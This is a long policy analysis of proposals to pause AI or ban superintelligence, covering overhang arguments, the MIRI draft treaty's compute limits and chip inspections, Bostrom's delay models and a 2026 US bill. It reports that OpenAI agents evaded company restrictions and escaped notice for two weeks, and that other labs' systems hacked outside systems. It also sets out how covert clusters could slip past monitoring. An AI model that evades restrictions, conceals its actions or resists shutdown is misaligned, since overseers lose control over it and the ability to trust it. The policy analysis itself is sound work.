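In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (September 2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that AI could advance dangerously fast once a pause ended. From 2006 to 2021 the computing power a given sum could buy doubled every two and a half years. At that rate, the same sum would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, developers could suddenly train much stronger systems. Belrose argued that researchers make AI safe by trial and error, and that a sudden jump would leave them little time to notice that a system misbehaves, correct it and test it again. Lifting the pause gradually would help, but she doubted that governments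 would manage it.

She also expected the pause to harm safety research directly, because researchers could test their ideas only on systems no stronger than GPT-4. She thought most of their theorising before 2020, when they had no general-purpose models to study, had led nowhere. Meanwhile, she expected less cautious developers to move to countries without a pause.

The growth in compute over a six-month pause is much less alarming. At Belrose's rate, chips become only about 15 per cent better value in that time. Companies also buy more chips every year, and the compute used to train AI models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. If companies had kept buying at that pace during the pause, they would have ended it with roughly twice the compute they started with, which is a noticeable increase but far less than a factor of 16.

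AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023) looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. That is some reason to doubt the overhang argument, though AI is unusual because it can help with the research that improves it. A reader of Belrose's essay replied that the jump occurs only if governments remove every limit when the pause ends. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* distinguishes the claim that an overhang makes a pause harmful from the weaker claim that it makes a pause less helpful than it first appears. Someone who accepts only the weaker claim may still favour a pause.

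A second paper by Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows what the stronger claim depends on. The model covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts. The total hazard *H* is the sum of the danger that builds up each month a system of a given strength is in use and the danger from each step to a stronger system. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). In the scenario without a pause, this probability is 75 per cent, again a figure from the AI Futures Project.

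Suppose a lab pauses for 12 months at the start and learns nothing about safety. Keeping the existing system in use for those months adds 0.028 to *H*. But the lab then has more compute and passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster, which subtracts 0.201. The probability of catastrophe falls by almost five percentage points. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the probability, because by then the system that stays in use is dangerous.

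In this model, faster progress after an early pause makes the world safer, the opposite of what Belrose feared. This result depends on the assumption that a step to a stronger system is equally dangerous whether developers take it quickly or slowly. Belrose thinks quick steps are more dangerous because people have less time to correct mistakes, and Gan accepts that, if so, faster catch-up could add risk. Nobody has measured whether the speed of a step changes its danger.

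Labs also don't have to use extra compute to move faster. In Gan's scenario, a lab that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and could use the rest for safety. It would probably do this only if a regulator insisted or its competitors did the same, so the danger of an overhang depends heavily on the rules that replace the pause.

### Whether six months was enough

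The Future of Life Institute admitted that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". It hoped the pause would at least build political will, and pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference as a precedent. Biologists had voluntarily stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and attendees at the conference agreed on rules under which most of the work could resume.

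The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments began in July 1974, lasted about seven months and led to useful rules, so a short pause can work. But the biologists worked mostly at universities and had no product to sell. They also only needed to contain organisms they could already handle in a laboratory, whereas AI developers were supposed to show that systems nobody had yet trained would be safe.

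The length of the pause was a compromise between opposing objections. Six months was short enough to limit the overhang and the risk of losing a national lead, but too short to write the safety rules and set up the regulators.

### What developers did

Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented on the letter. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he did not present this as agreement to a pause. In May Google announced that it was training a new model, Gemini. By December Google was advertising that the largest version of Gemini beat GPT-4 on most standard tests.

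On 30 May Altman and Hassabis signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, as Goudarzi (2023) reported. It did not call for a pause. The same day the institute complained that there had been "no hint of a pause, or even a slowdown" and that competition had intensified (Future of Life Institute's *FLI on A Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps* (2023)). Hassabis had asked governments to ban weapons he did not make, but he did not sign the letter asking for a pause in his own company's main work.

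Governments did not impose a moratorium either. When the six months ended, the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) listed hearings in the US Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said there had been "a lot of talk" but no new laws. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of the institute, said he had signed partly to make experts' fears known and had found the public response "mindblowing". The letter was much more successful at drawing public attention than at persuading developers to pause, although some of that attention was probably due to ChatGPT, which had already made AI a public concern.

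Developers have since gone far beyond GPT-4, which Reuters described in 2023 as a system that could hold a conversation, compose songs and summarise long documents. By mid-August 2026, AI agents at OpenAI were running for 3.1 working days for every day its human researchers worked, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* (2026). People still did nearly all the high-level planning, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a human to intervene at least once.

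OpenAI's chief scientist now says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in September 2026 for slowing down to gain a year or two for safety research. The Future of Life Institute no longer asks for a pause of fixed length, and its 2025 statement on superintelligence calls for a conditional prohibition.

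## The 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence and the draft treaties

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published another appeal, this time for a ban. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, a single sentence of 30 words, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would end only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and once the public strongly supported the project.

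The signatories ranged from Prince Harry to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, according to Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also lists an adviser to the Pope, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, and Mike Mullen, once the highest-ranking officer in the US armed forces. Beatrice Fihn, who led the Nobel-winning campaign for a treaty against nuclear weapons, also signed. The institute has since counted 71,390 signatures, more than twice as many as the pause letter.

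In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 per cent wanted nobody to develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not quite show that, because someone can want regulation without objecting to the race.

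### Who would lift the ban

This prohibition would last until both conditions were met, whereas the pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months. The prohibition is also narrower than the pause, because it would let companies train systems far more powerful than GPT-4 as long as none was superintelligent.

Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Regulators make similar demands of aircraft and drug manufacturers, who know which tests their products must pass. But nobody yet knows how to show that a superintelligence would be safe, so for now the demand amounts to a ban.

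The signatories did not say who would judge whether the conditions had been met. A scientific consensus might be established by a survey, a vote of national academies or an expert panel. If it has to be nearly unanimous, a few sceptics could keep the ban in force indefinitely. Including the developers' own scientists would mean that some of the judges had a financial interest in the answer. Public buy-in is no easier to define. The institute polled Americans, but a superintelligence would affect people in every country.

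Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, have drafted a treaty that gives a more definite answer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) suggest that leaders might lift the restrictions once researchers have a years-long record of solving AI control problems and agree that their methods work. They would also want strong safeguards against misuse and a single, globally monitored project to build the technology. But these conditions appear only in the commentary. The draft treaty has no end date, and only its Executive Council can amend it, by consensus. The council's initial members would be the United States and China. In practice, those two governments would decide whether the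 conditions had been met, and either could keep the ban in force.

### Limits on training and chips

Scher and colleagues admit that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and they call their numbers guesses. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as hotlines between Washington and Beijing and advance notice of large training runs. The full agreement relies on the fact that training the most capable AI takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips, which inspectors can find and count.

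The draft measures a training run by its total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps the chips perform.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The last rule covers models trained before the treaty. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models using more than 10²⁴ FLOP each. Anyone can download many of these models, so governments cannot recall them, but governments can try to stop people from making them much more capable.

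To enforce these limits, governments would have 120 days to find every group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and start monitoring it. The H100 is an Nvidia chip widely used for AI, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Companies would still own their chips. Large data centres could stay where they were, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them to a monitored site and use them remotely.

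Governments would use sales records, satellite images, data on electricity use and whistleblower tips to search for undeclared chips. Scher and colleagues think a site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide and that intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find.

Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, which is feasible because few companies can make them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines that print the finest circuits.

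Monitored chips could still run existing AI systems such as ChatGPT. To check that nobody was using them to train new systems, inspectors could install cameras, measure power use and rerun samples of the declared work. They could also limit the speed of the cables between chips, because training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

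### A training run against the limits

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model V3 with about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times the proposed limit. The treaty would prohibit a company from repeating that run, even in a monitored data centre.

Suppose the company trained a model in secret with 16 H100s, the largest group it could keep without monitoring. On the draft's fairly optimistic assumptions, each chip performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, so all 16 perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶. They would pass 10²² FLOP, where monitoring should begin, in 7.3 days, and the prohibited level in two years. Matching V3's training compute would take six years. With 1,000 chips the company could match it in five weeks, but it would have to hide them all.

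The company could instead ask to train a model with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used for V3. It would have to show inspectors all its code and training data and use only techniques on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector, both on site, would each have to approve the run in writing.

The treaty would be much worse at preventing modest violations than giant training runs. By the same arithmetic, a hidden cluster of 100 chips, about the size that Scher and colleagues expect to be hard to find, would reach the prohibited level in four months and match V3 in just under a year, but it would need more than 30 years for a run 100 times over the limit.

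### Research, inspection and force

Limiting compute is not enough, because researchers keep finding ways to do more with less of it. Scher and colleagues would therefore prohibit or control research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into better AI chips and into training across many scattered sites. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work. Some organisations would have American and Chinese auditors on site. Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the ban last.

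Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Executive Council approved the request by consensus, the host country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. But the council would have only two members, China and the United States, so either could block an inspection on its own territory. The same consensus rule paralysed the Geneva talks. Each country could still use its own spies and satellites, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad.

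A government with credible evidence that someone was building superintelligence could act without the council's permission, but the council would review it afterwards. The government should normally try sanctions and diplomacy first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, and the other members would promise not to treat this as aggression. The same would apply to countries that never joined. A member could leave with a year's notice, but only after giving up its large AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

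These powers make the draft far more intrusive than the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, which Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent for preventing a dangerous technology. The laser protocol has no inspections. Scher and colleagues believe that one hidden superintelligence would endanger the world, which one hidden laser would not have done. Their precedents for using force are nuclear, and include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. If the United States suspected a secret project in China and China vetoed an inspection, the treaty's final remedy would be an attack on China, which has nuclear weapons.

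### Why no state should want superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, believe that states would rarely need to use such force. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape human control and cause human extinction. The people of a country that built one would therefore die along with everyone else. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, compares this with nuclear war. North Korea broke international rules to get nuclear weapons but has not used them, because its leaders do not want to die.

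They accept that a reckless government might go ahead if it thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing it wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. They think these odds are badly wrong and that leaders who understood the real odds would want a treaty for their own survival. If one leader remained unconvinced, the others could threaten force and, if necessary, use it.

The argument holds if building superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, but many people who take the danger seriously doubt that it would. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's view that the risk of an AI takeover is high "but not extremely high", perhaps between 1 and 40 per cent. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely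 bad outcome from AI that surpasses people at every task. That result is alarming, but it is far from agreement that everyone would die.

If the risk is closer to MacAskill's range, a government could rationally hope to gain from superintelligence and might fear a rival's more than its own. It could still prefer that nobody build one, just as the Pentagon came to prefer a world without blinding lasers. There would therefore still be a case for a treaty, but the treaty would no longer be self-enforcing. Each side would need to check that the other was complying, because either might gain by cheating.

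Several British politicians have used Yudkowsky and Soares's argument to propose a national policy. Des Browne, a former defence secretary, writes in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late* (2026) that no state has an interest in a technology "that no one can control". He wants Britain to ban superintelligence at home and then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. Philip Hunt, a former Labour minister, calls for Britain to lead an international moratorium. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, he admits that military powers have a "clear incentive" to seek a decisive advantage from superintelligence, but thinks they would endanger themselves if they lost control of their own armed forces.

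A British ban would matter more than the country's size suggests, because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Its head, Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined. But Google could move the work abroad, and most of the other leading developers are American or Chinese. Hunt also cites Britain's rules on in vitro fertilisation (IVF) as evidence that the country can regulate a technology before it has fully arrived. But those rules date from 1990, twelve years after the first IVF baby was born, so they are a better example of regulating something people can already see.

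Andrea Miotti, the founder of the London-based campaign group ControlAI, asks the United States to ban superintelligence at home and then seek a treaty (*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, 2026). More than 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have called for binding limits, up to and including a ban.

### Whether rivals could trust each other

Muhammad Amir, a security researcher at Deakin University, doubts that Washington or Beijing would stop without proof that the other had. In *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't* (Australian Institute of International Affairs, 2026), he accepts nuclear arms control as a model for AI rules but not for enforcing them. A nuclear programme needs rare materials and visible facilities, whereas AI depends on data, algorithms, compute and talent spread across the world. Within a year of the United States restricting sales of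 advanced chips to China, the Chinese company SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for a Huawei phone.

Amir underrates how concentrated chip production is. Inspectors can count chips and measure the electricity a data centre uses, even though they cannot look inside a model as they can a reactor. The SMIC example is a stronger objection, because it shows that a determined government can build its own supply chain, and monitoring becomes harder the longer it has to do so.

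Amir prefers rules that benefit each country whatever its rivals do, such as requiring a human to authorise every use of lethal force. He expects armies to want this for their own safety. But a country may gain by breaking these rules too. Drones in Ukraine hit more targets when software takes over after the pilot's signal is jammed, and Russia and the United States have just blocked binding rules on such weapons in Geneva.

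### How better algorithms erode a limit on compute

According to an estimate that Scher and colleagues use, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls to a third every year. If that continued, after four years a training run at the treaty's limit would produce a model that would have taken 81 times as much compute at the start. To keep the same degree of control, inspectors would also have to lower the monitoring threshold from 16 H100s to about five after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would exceed it.

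Progress can also come in jumps. The same source estimates that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary compute sevenfold. Miotti fears that within a few years superintelligence might need so little hardware that nobody could monitor it, and that even terrorists could eventually build it.

The ban on research is meant to prevent this, but governments would find it the hardest part of the treaty to check. Scher and colleagues concede that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without attracting attention. They were also writing in 2025, when existing systems did not seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. By August 2026, OpenAI's agents were doing a good deal of the company's research. If permitted systems can do forbidden research, inspectors have to monitor what every large data centre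 is running as well as what it is training, which Scher and colleagues say might be impossible.

### The legal problem of banning an outcome

The 2025 statement would ban a result, a machine that outperforms people, and a law written that way would leave developers unsure what was prohibited. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so a company might break the law without knowing, or claim afterwards that it could not have known. Its lawyers could also argue that a system fell short of the definition because people were still better at a few tasks. The statement's preamble describes AI that surpasses all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the institute's announcement says "most", and developers might reach one level well before the other.

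The definition in the MIRI draft is no easier to apply. It covers any AI able to "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity", which nobody can safely test. The draft therefore includes a legal presumption that a developer who exceeds its compute limits without permission was trying to build superintelligence. A prosecutor would need to prove only how much compute the developer had used.

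The draft's limit on compute gives companies a clear rule, but it may not separate dangerous models from safe ones. The American ban on assault weapons in 1994 listed particular models and features, so manufacturers knew what they could sell, but many equally deadly rifles stayed legal. A limit on compute would likewise stop some harmless large models and miss a dangerous small one. The draft allows exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars, and officials could lower the limits quickly if small models became more capable. Its rule on research is vague, however, because it covers work that would "materially advance" towards superintelligence, and scientists would have to ask officials what that meant.

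### What delay would cost

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make the danger widely known, has since made the most detailed case against a long delay. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that people could control might cure disease and ageing. Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive now.

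His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. People now have an average of 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that everyone's risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. If the probability of failure is *x*, launching increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 exceeds 40, so for any risk below about 97 per cent. If success added only 20 years of life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

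A second model lets people wait while researchers make the technology safer. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ = 1/40 before a successful launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 after it. The delay that gives people the longest expected lives is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

and if the result is negative, it is best to launch at once. Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The best delay is then 9.4 years, by which time the risk is about 19 per cent. Another year of research would reduce it by only about two percentage points, no longer enough to make up for the people who would die while waiting. The version posted online, also titled *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives these delays:

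| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The delays are short when research is very fast, because the work is soon done. They are often short when research is very slow too, because waiting achieves little. Caring less about the distant future usually makes the delays longer. If people valued next year's life 3 per cent less than this year's, the delay of 9.4 years would become 11.3 years.

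Bostrom also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes, and a temporary ban might become permanent. He thinks an international prohibition with good verification could avoid some of these dangers, but would make a permanent ban more likely because there would be nowhere left to continue the work. He does not present the models as a policy recommendation.

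In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's push for faster development "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

Most of the disagreement concerns what the models leave out. People who care whether humanity survives, and not only how long they live, should accept much less risk. In a LessWrong exchange on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct approach, or the one he would endorse overall. His earlier work showed that very long delays can be worthwhile if future generations count and waiting makes extinction less likely.

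Bostrom notes that the risk in the simplest model can stand for the expected share of people who die. The model would therefore justify killing 96 per cent of humanity for certain if the survivors then lived for 1,400 years. Few people would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy is a poor guide to such a decision.

The benefits are at least as speculative as the harms. No AI has cured ageing, and the figure of 1,400 years depends on a successful superintelligence doing so quickly and for everyone. Bostrom acknowledges that a delay of up to 50 years might make sense if medicine could soon slow ageing without superintelligence, but he does not estimate how likely such a medical advance is.

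Bostrom would prefer developers to move quickly until they have a system that could become superintelligent, then pause for months or a few years before fully deploying it. Researchers would learn much more from that system than from weaker ones. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once such a system exists, governments have to control everyone who can run it as well as everyone who might train another. Bostrom's pause would also have to begin when the system was most valuable to its owner, and he estimates that the leading developer would be only a few months ahead of its competitors.

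## The 2026 bills to ban superintelligence

The campaign for a ban reached the US Congress in 2026. In March Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, drafted a moratorium on building AI data centres. The draft quotes the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 statement on superintelligence (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). On 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

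The act would permanently ban superintelligence, pause work on the most advanced AI systems, and set up a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license later systems. A British bill of the same year also seeks to ban superintelligence, which is the policy Browne recommends for Britain. The American bill would have far more effect because most leading developers are American.

### What the act would forbid

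The act defines superintelligence in two ways, and a system would need to meet only one of them. The first definition compares the system with people, and its wording changed within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar from early September, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. In the version they introduced, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks to meet this definition, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). A system that only equals people at many tasks would meet the first wording but not the second.

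The second definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, and closely resembles the one in MIRI's draft treaty. In the summary, Sanders and Casar gave "overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government" as an example of disempowerment. Undermining a government is much easier than overthrowing one, and a prosecutor might argue that a system that could run an effective propaganda campaign could undermine the government.

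Unlike the prohibition in the 2025 statement, the ban has no conditions that would end it. Congress would have to pass a new law.

Systems that fall well short of superintelligence could also be illegal. The act defines a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six, according to the libertarian magazine Reason. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them, and this would apply to systems that a company used only internally. The list includes the ability to:

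- automate AI research and development, or greatly accelerate it;
- get round restrictions to hack into computers;
- help people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The last three appear in Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). When the sponsors first announced the bill, they also said it would ban systems with dangerous abilities "like subverting shutdown commands".

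The ban on possession could affect people outside AI companies. Anyone can download some fairly capable models, and a person who kept one on a home computer would possess a banned system if it had a listed ability.

### The pause and the penalties

The pause would begin as soon as the act became law. It would cover systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training. DeepSeek's V3, which used about 3 × 10²⁴, would fall below that threshold. At the speed per chip that Scher and colleagues assume, a company with 1,000 H100s would need almost four months to reach the threshold. The pause would therefore affect companies with large data centres and hardly anyone else.

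Better algorithms would weaken this limit, as they would the treaty's. If algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues assume, after about 13 months a training run the size of V3's would produce a system as capable as one that needed 10²⁵ operations at the start. The ban on superintelligence would still apply to small training runs, because it depends on what a system can do, regardless of the compute used to train it.

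The pause would end once the new department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI, Stan reports. They would also have to submit their plans before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public.

The pause could end without anyone proving that advanced AI was safe, so its length would depend heavily on the president. A president could shorten it by quickly filling the department with people willing to write lenient rules, or prolong it by leaving posts empty for years. Heyns's proposed moratorium on autonomous weapons also depended on a political decision, but that decision required many governments to agree on a framework.

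People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the government dissolves the company. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that someone built.

The criminal penalties would cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason. This partly deals with the difficulty of predicting a model's abilities before training it. If a company trained a model knowing that it might well acquire a banned ability, the company could not use its uncertainty as a defense. But every leading developer knows this about nearly every new model, so the rule could make ordinary work at these companies a crime.

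### The evidence the sponsors had

Sanders and Casar could cite recent events in support of a ban, whereas Human Rights Watch had to rely on predictions when it called for a ban on autonomous weapons in 2012. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that in July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and worked together to break the company's restrictions. It also says that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach, and that Anthropic and Meta had acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems.

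The agents were looking for answers to an assignment during a safety exercise, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The incident was far less serious than the disasters Sanders fears, which he compares to Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Still, supporters of a ban had predicted that capable systems would work around human instructions and conceal it, and on this account the agents did both. People can no longer dismiss loss of control as unobserved, though the claim that it could lead to catastrophe is still a prediction.

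The two-week delay also suggests that a regulator could have trouble enforcing the act. A system can do several of the things the act bans without anyone noticing. A government department would depend largely on what companies knew about their own systems, and in this case the company was slow to find out.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and did not want anyone to gamble on it. Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind, speaking in a personal capacity, thought the current path would most likely end in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Unlike most signatories of the 2015 letter against autonomous weapons, both were asking lawmakers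 to restrict their own employers. Their statements do not show what most of their colleagues think.

### Whether the act would ban current AI

If the act had been law in late 2026, prosecutors applying its first definition to Claude, Anthropic's AI system, would have had to decide which humans to compare it with. Claude can write software, analyse documents and answer medical or legal questions better than most adults, partly because most adults have no training in these subjects. It would beat the best specialist in each field less often. If a court listed 100 cognitive tasks, and Claude beat the average adult at 80 of them and the best specialist at 30, it would be superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second.

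The summary from early September refers only to "human" performance, which could mean either. Under that wording, Claude might well have counted as superintelligent, since it would only have needed to match people across a broad range of tasks. The later wording makes this less likely but does not rule it out.

The second definition would be of little use to prosecutors. No public evidence suggests that Claude could destroy or disempower humanity, and nobody could safely test whether it could.

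They would have a much easier case with the precursor characteristics, because one would be enough. The clearest is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. On 5 November METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development. METR had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

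At twice the earlier rate, a year's progress takes six months. If AI accounts for more than half of the increase, Anthropic would have progressed at less than 1.5 times the earlier rate without it, so AI made progress more than a third faster. A court might not agree that this was "greatly" faster. But as Reason points out, the act would also ban a system that can "automate" research, with no qualifier on that word. The research that OpenAI's agents were doing by August would probably meet that description.

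Prosecutors could also rely on other characteristics. The sponsors say Anthropic has acknowledged that its AI hacked into other companies' systems. A coding agent can alter the program that runs it if someone gives it access, and a strict judge might count this as modifying its own functions.

Reason concludes that the act would outlaw the systems that leading AI companies are developing today. It cites the sponsors, who said when they introduced the bill that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers, both of which are abilities on the list.

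This criticism seems right about the wording, but the sponsors may not see it as a criticism. Casar said in September that AI models had become "so powerful they cannot be properly controlled" and that Congress should ban such systems immediately. According to the sponsors' summary, companies could also comply in a less drastic way, by removing dangerous capabilities under the new department's supervision. It is unclear how well that would work, because a model can use the same programming skill to fix a hospital's software, improve an AI system or break into a computer. Removing the dangerous uses might also damage the harmless ones.

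Reason also objects that the act would ban systems for what they could do, not for harm they have done. Every preemptive prohibition does this, including the ban on blinding lasers, so it is a weak argument against this act in particular. The more serious problem is that the act's provisions are inconsistent. Sanders and Casar present the pause as temporary, with development resuming under the department's rules. But if the leading systems already have a precursor characteristic, the act, read literally, would keep them illegal after the pause ended, permanently banning much of what it is meant only to pause.

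Some people who share the sponsors' fears also think the act goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar "deserve credit for taking superintelligence seriously", but that he wanted "a more measured approach". On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, proposed a far milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act. According to Common Dreams, it would have a federal agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

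### What the ban would cost

Casar said the act would not pause all AI systems, and spoke enthusiastically about the "medical breakthroughs" AI could bring. This is a good answer for specialised systems. A program that finds tumours in scans needs far less than 10²⁵ operations to train and would probably have none of the banned characteristics, so hospitals could keep using it and engineers could keep improving it.

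That answer is weaker for general-purpose systems. A model with enough biological knowledge to help design a drug may also have enough to help design a pathogen, which would bring it under the ban on systems that help people design weapons. Medical researchers would then have to do without the most capable models, or wait for versions that could not help design pathogens. How much they would lose depends on how much of the work specialised systems could do, and nobody knows that yet.

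The act would also give up any benefits of superintelligence. Even without accepting Bostrom's models, someone who thinks superintelligence is too dangerous today but might be safe in 30 years has a good reason to support a conditional prohibition and much less reason to support a permanent one. The sponsors could answer this objection by adding the 2025 statement's two conditions, scientific consensus and public support.

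### China and the United Nations

Because a ban in the United States would not stop a Chinese company, the act would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a compulsory pause at home without such an agreement. Sanders compared the task to nuclear arms control, telling Cappelletti that Ronald Reagan "was smart enough to understand that he had to sit down with Gorbachev". Reagan and Gorbachev agreed in 1987 to destroy missiles that their countries had already built and that inspectors could count, whereas Sanders wants an agreement on superintelligence, which neither the United States nor China has.

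The act would also make export controls part of the policy against superintelligence, and this could get in the way of an agreement. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* describes the same tension in a plan by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Amodei would slow China down by restricting its access to chips, improving security at American companies and cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another. He would also offer China a deal with several parts:

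- The two countries would ban certain dangerous uses of AI, such as designing biological weapons.
- Developers would test models before release for risks in cybersecurity and biology, and for whether the models behave as intended.
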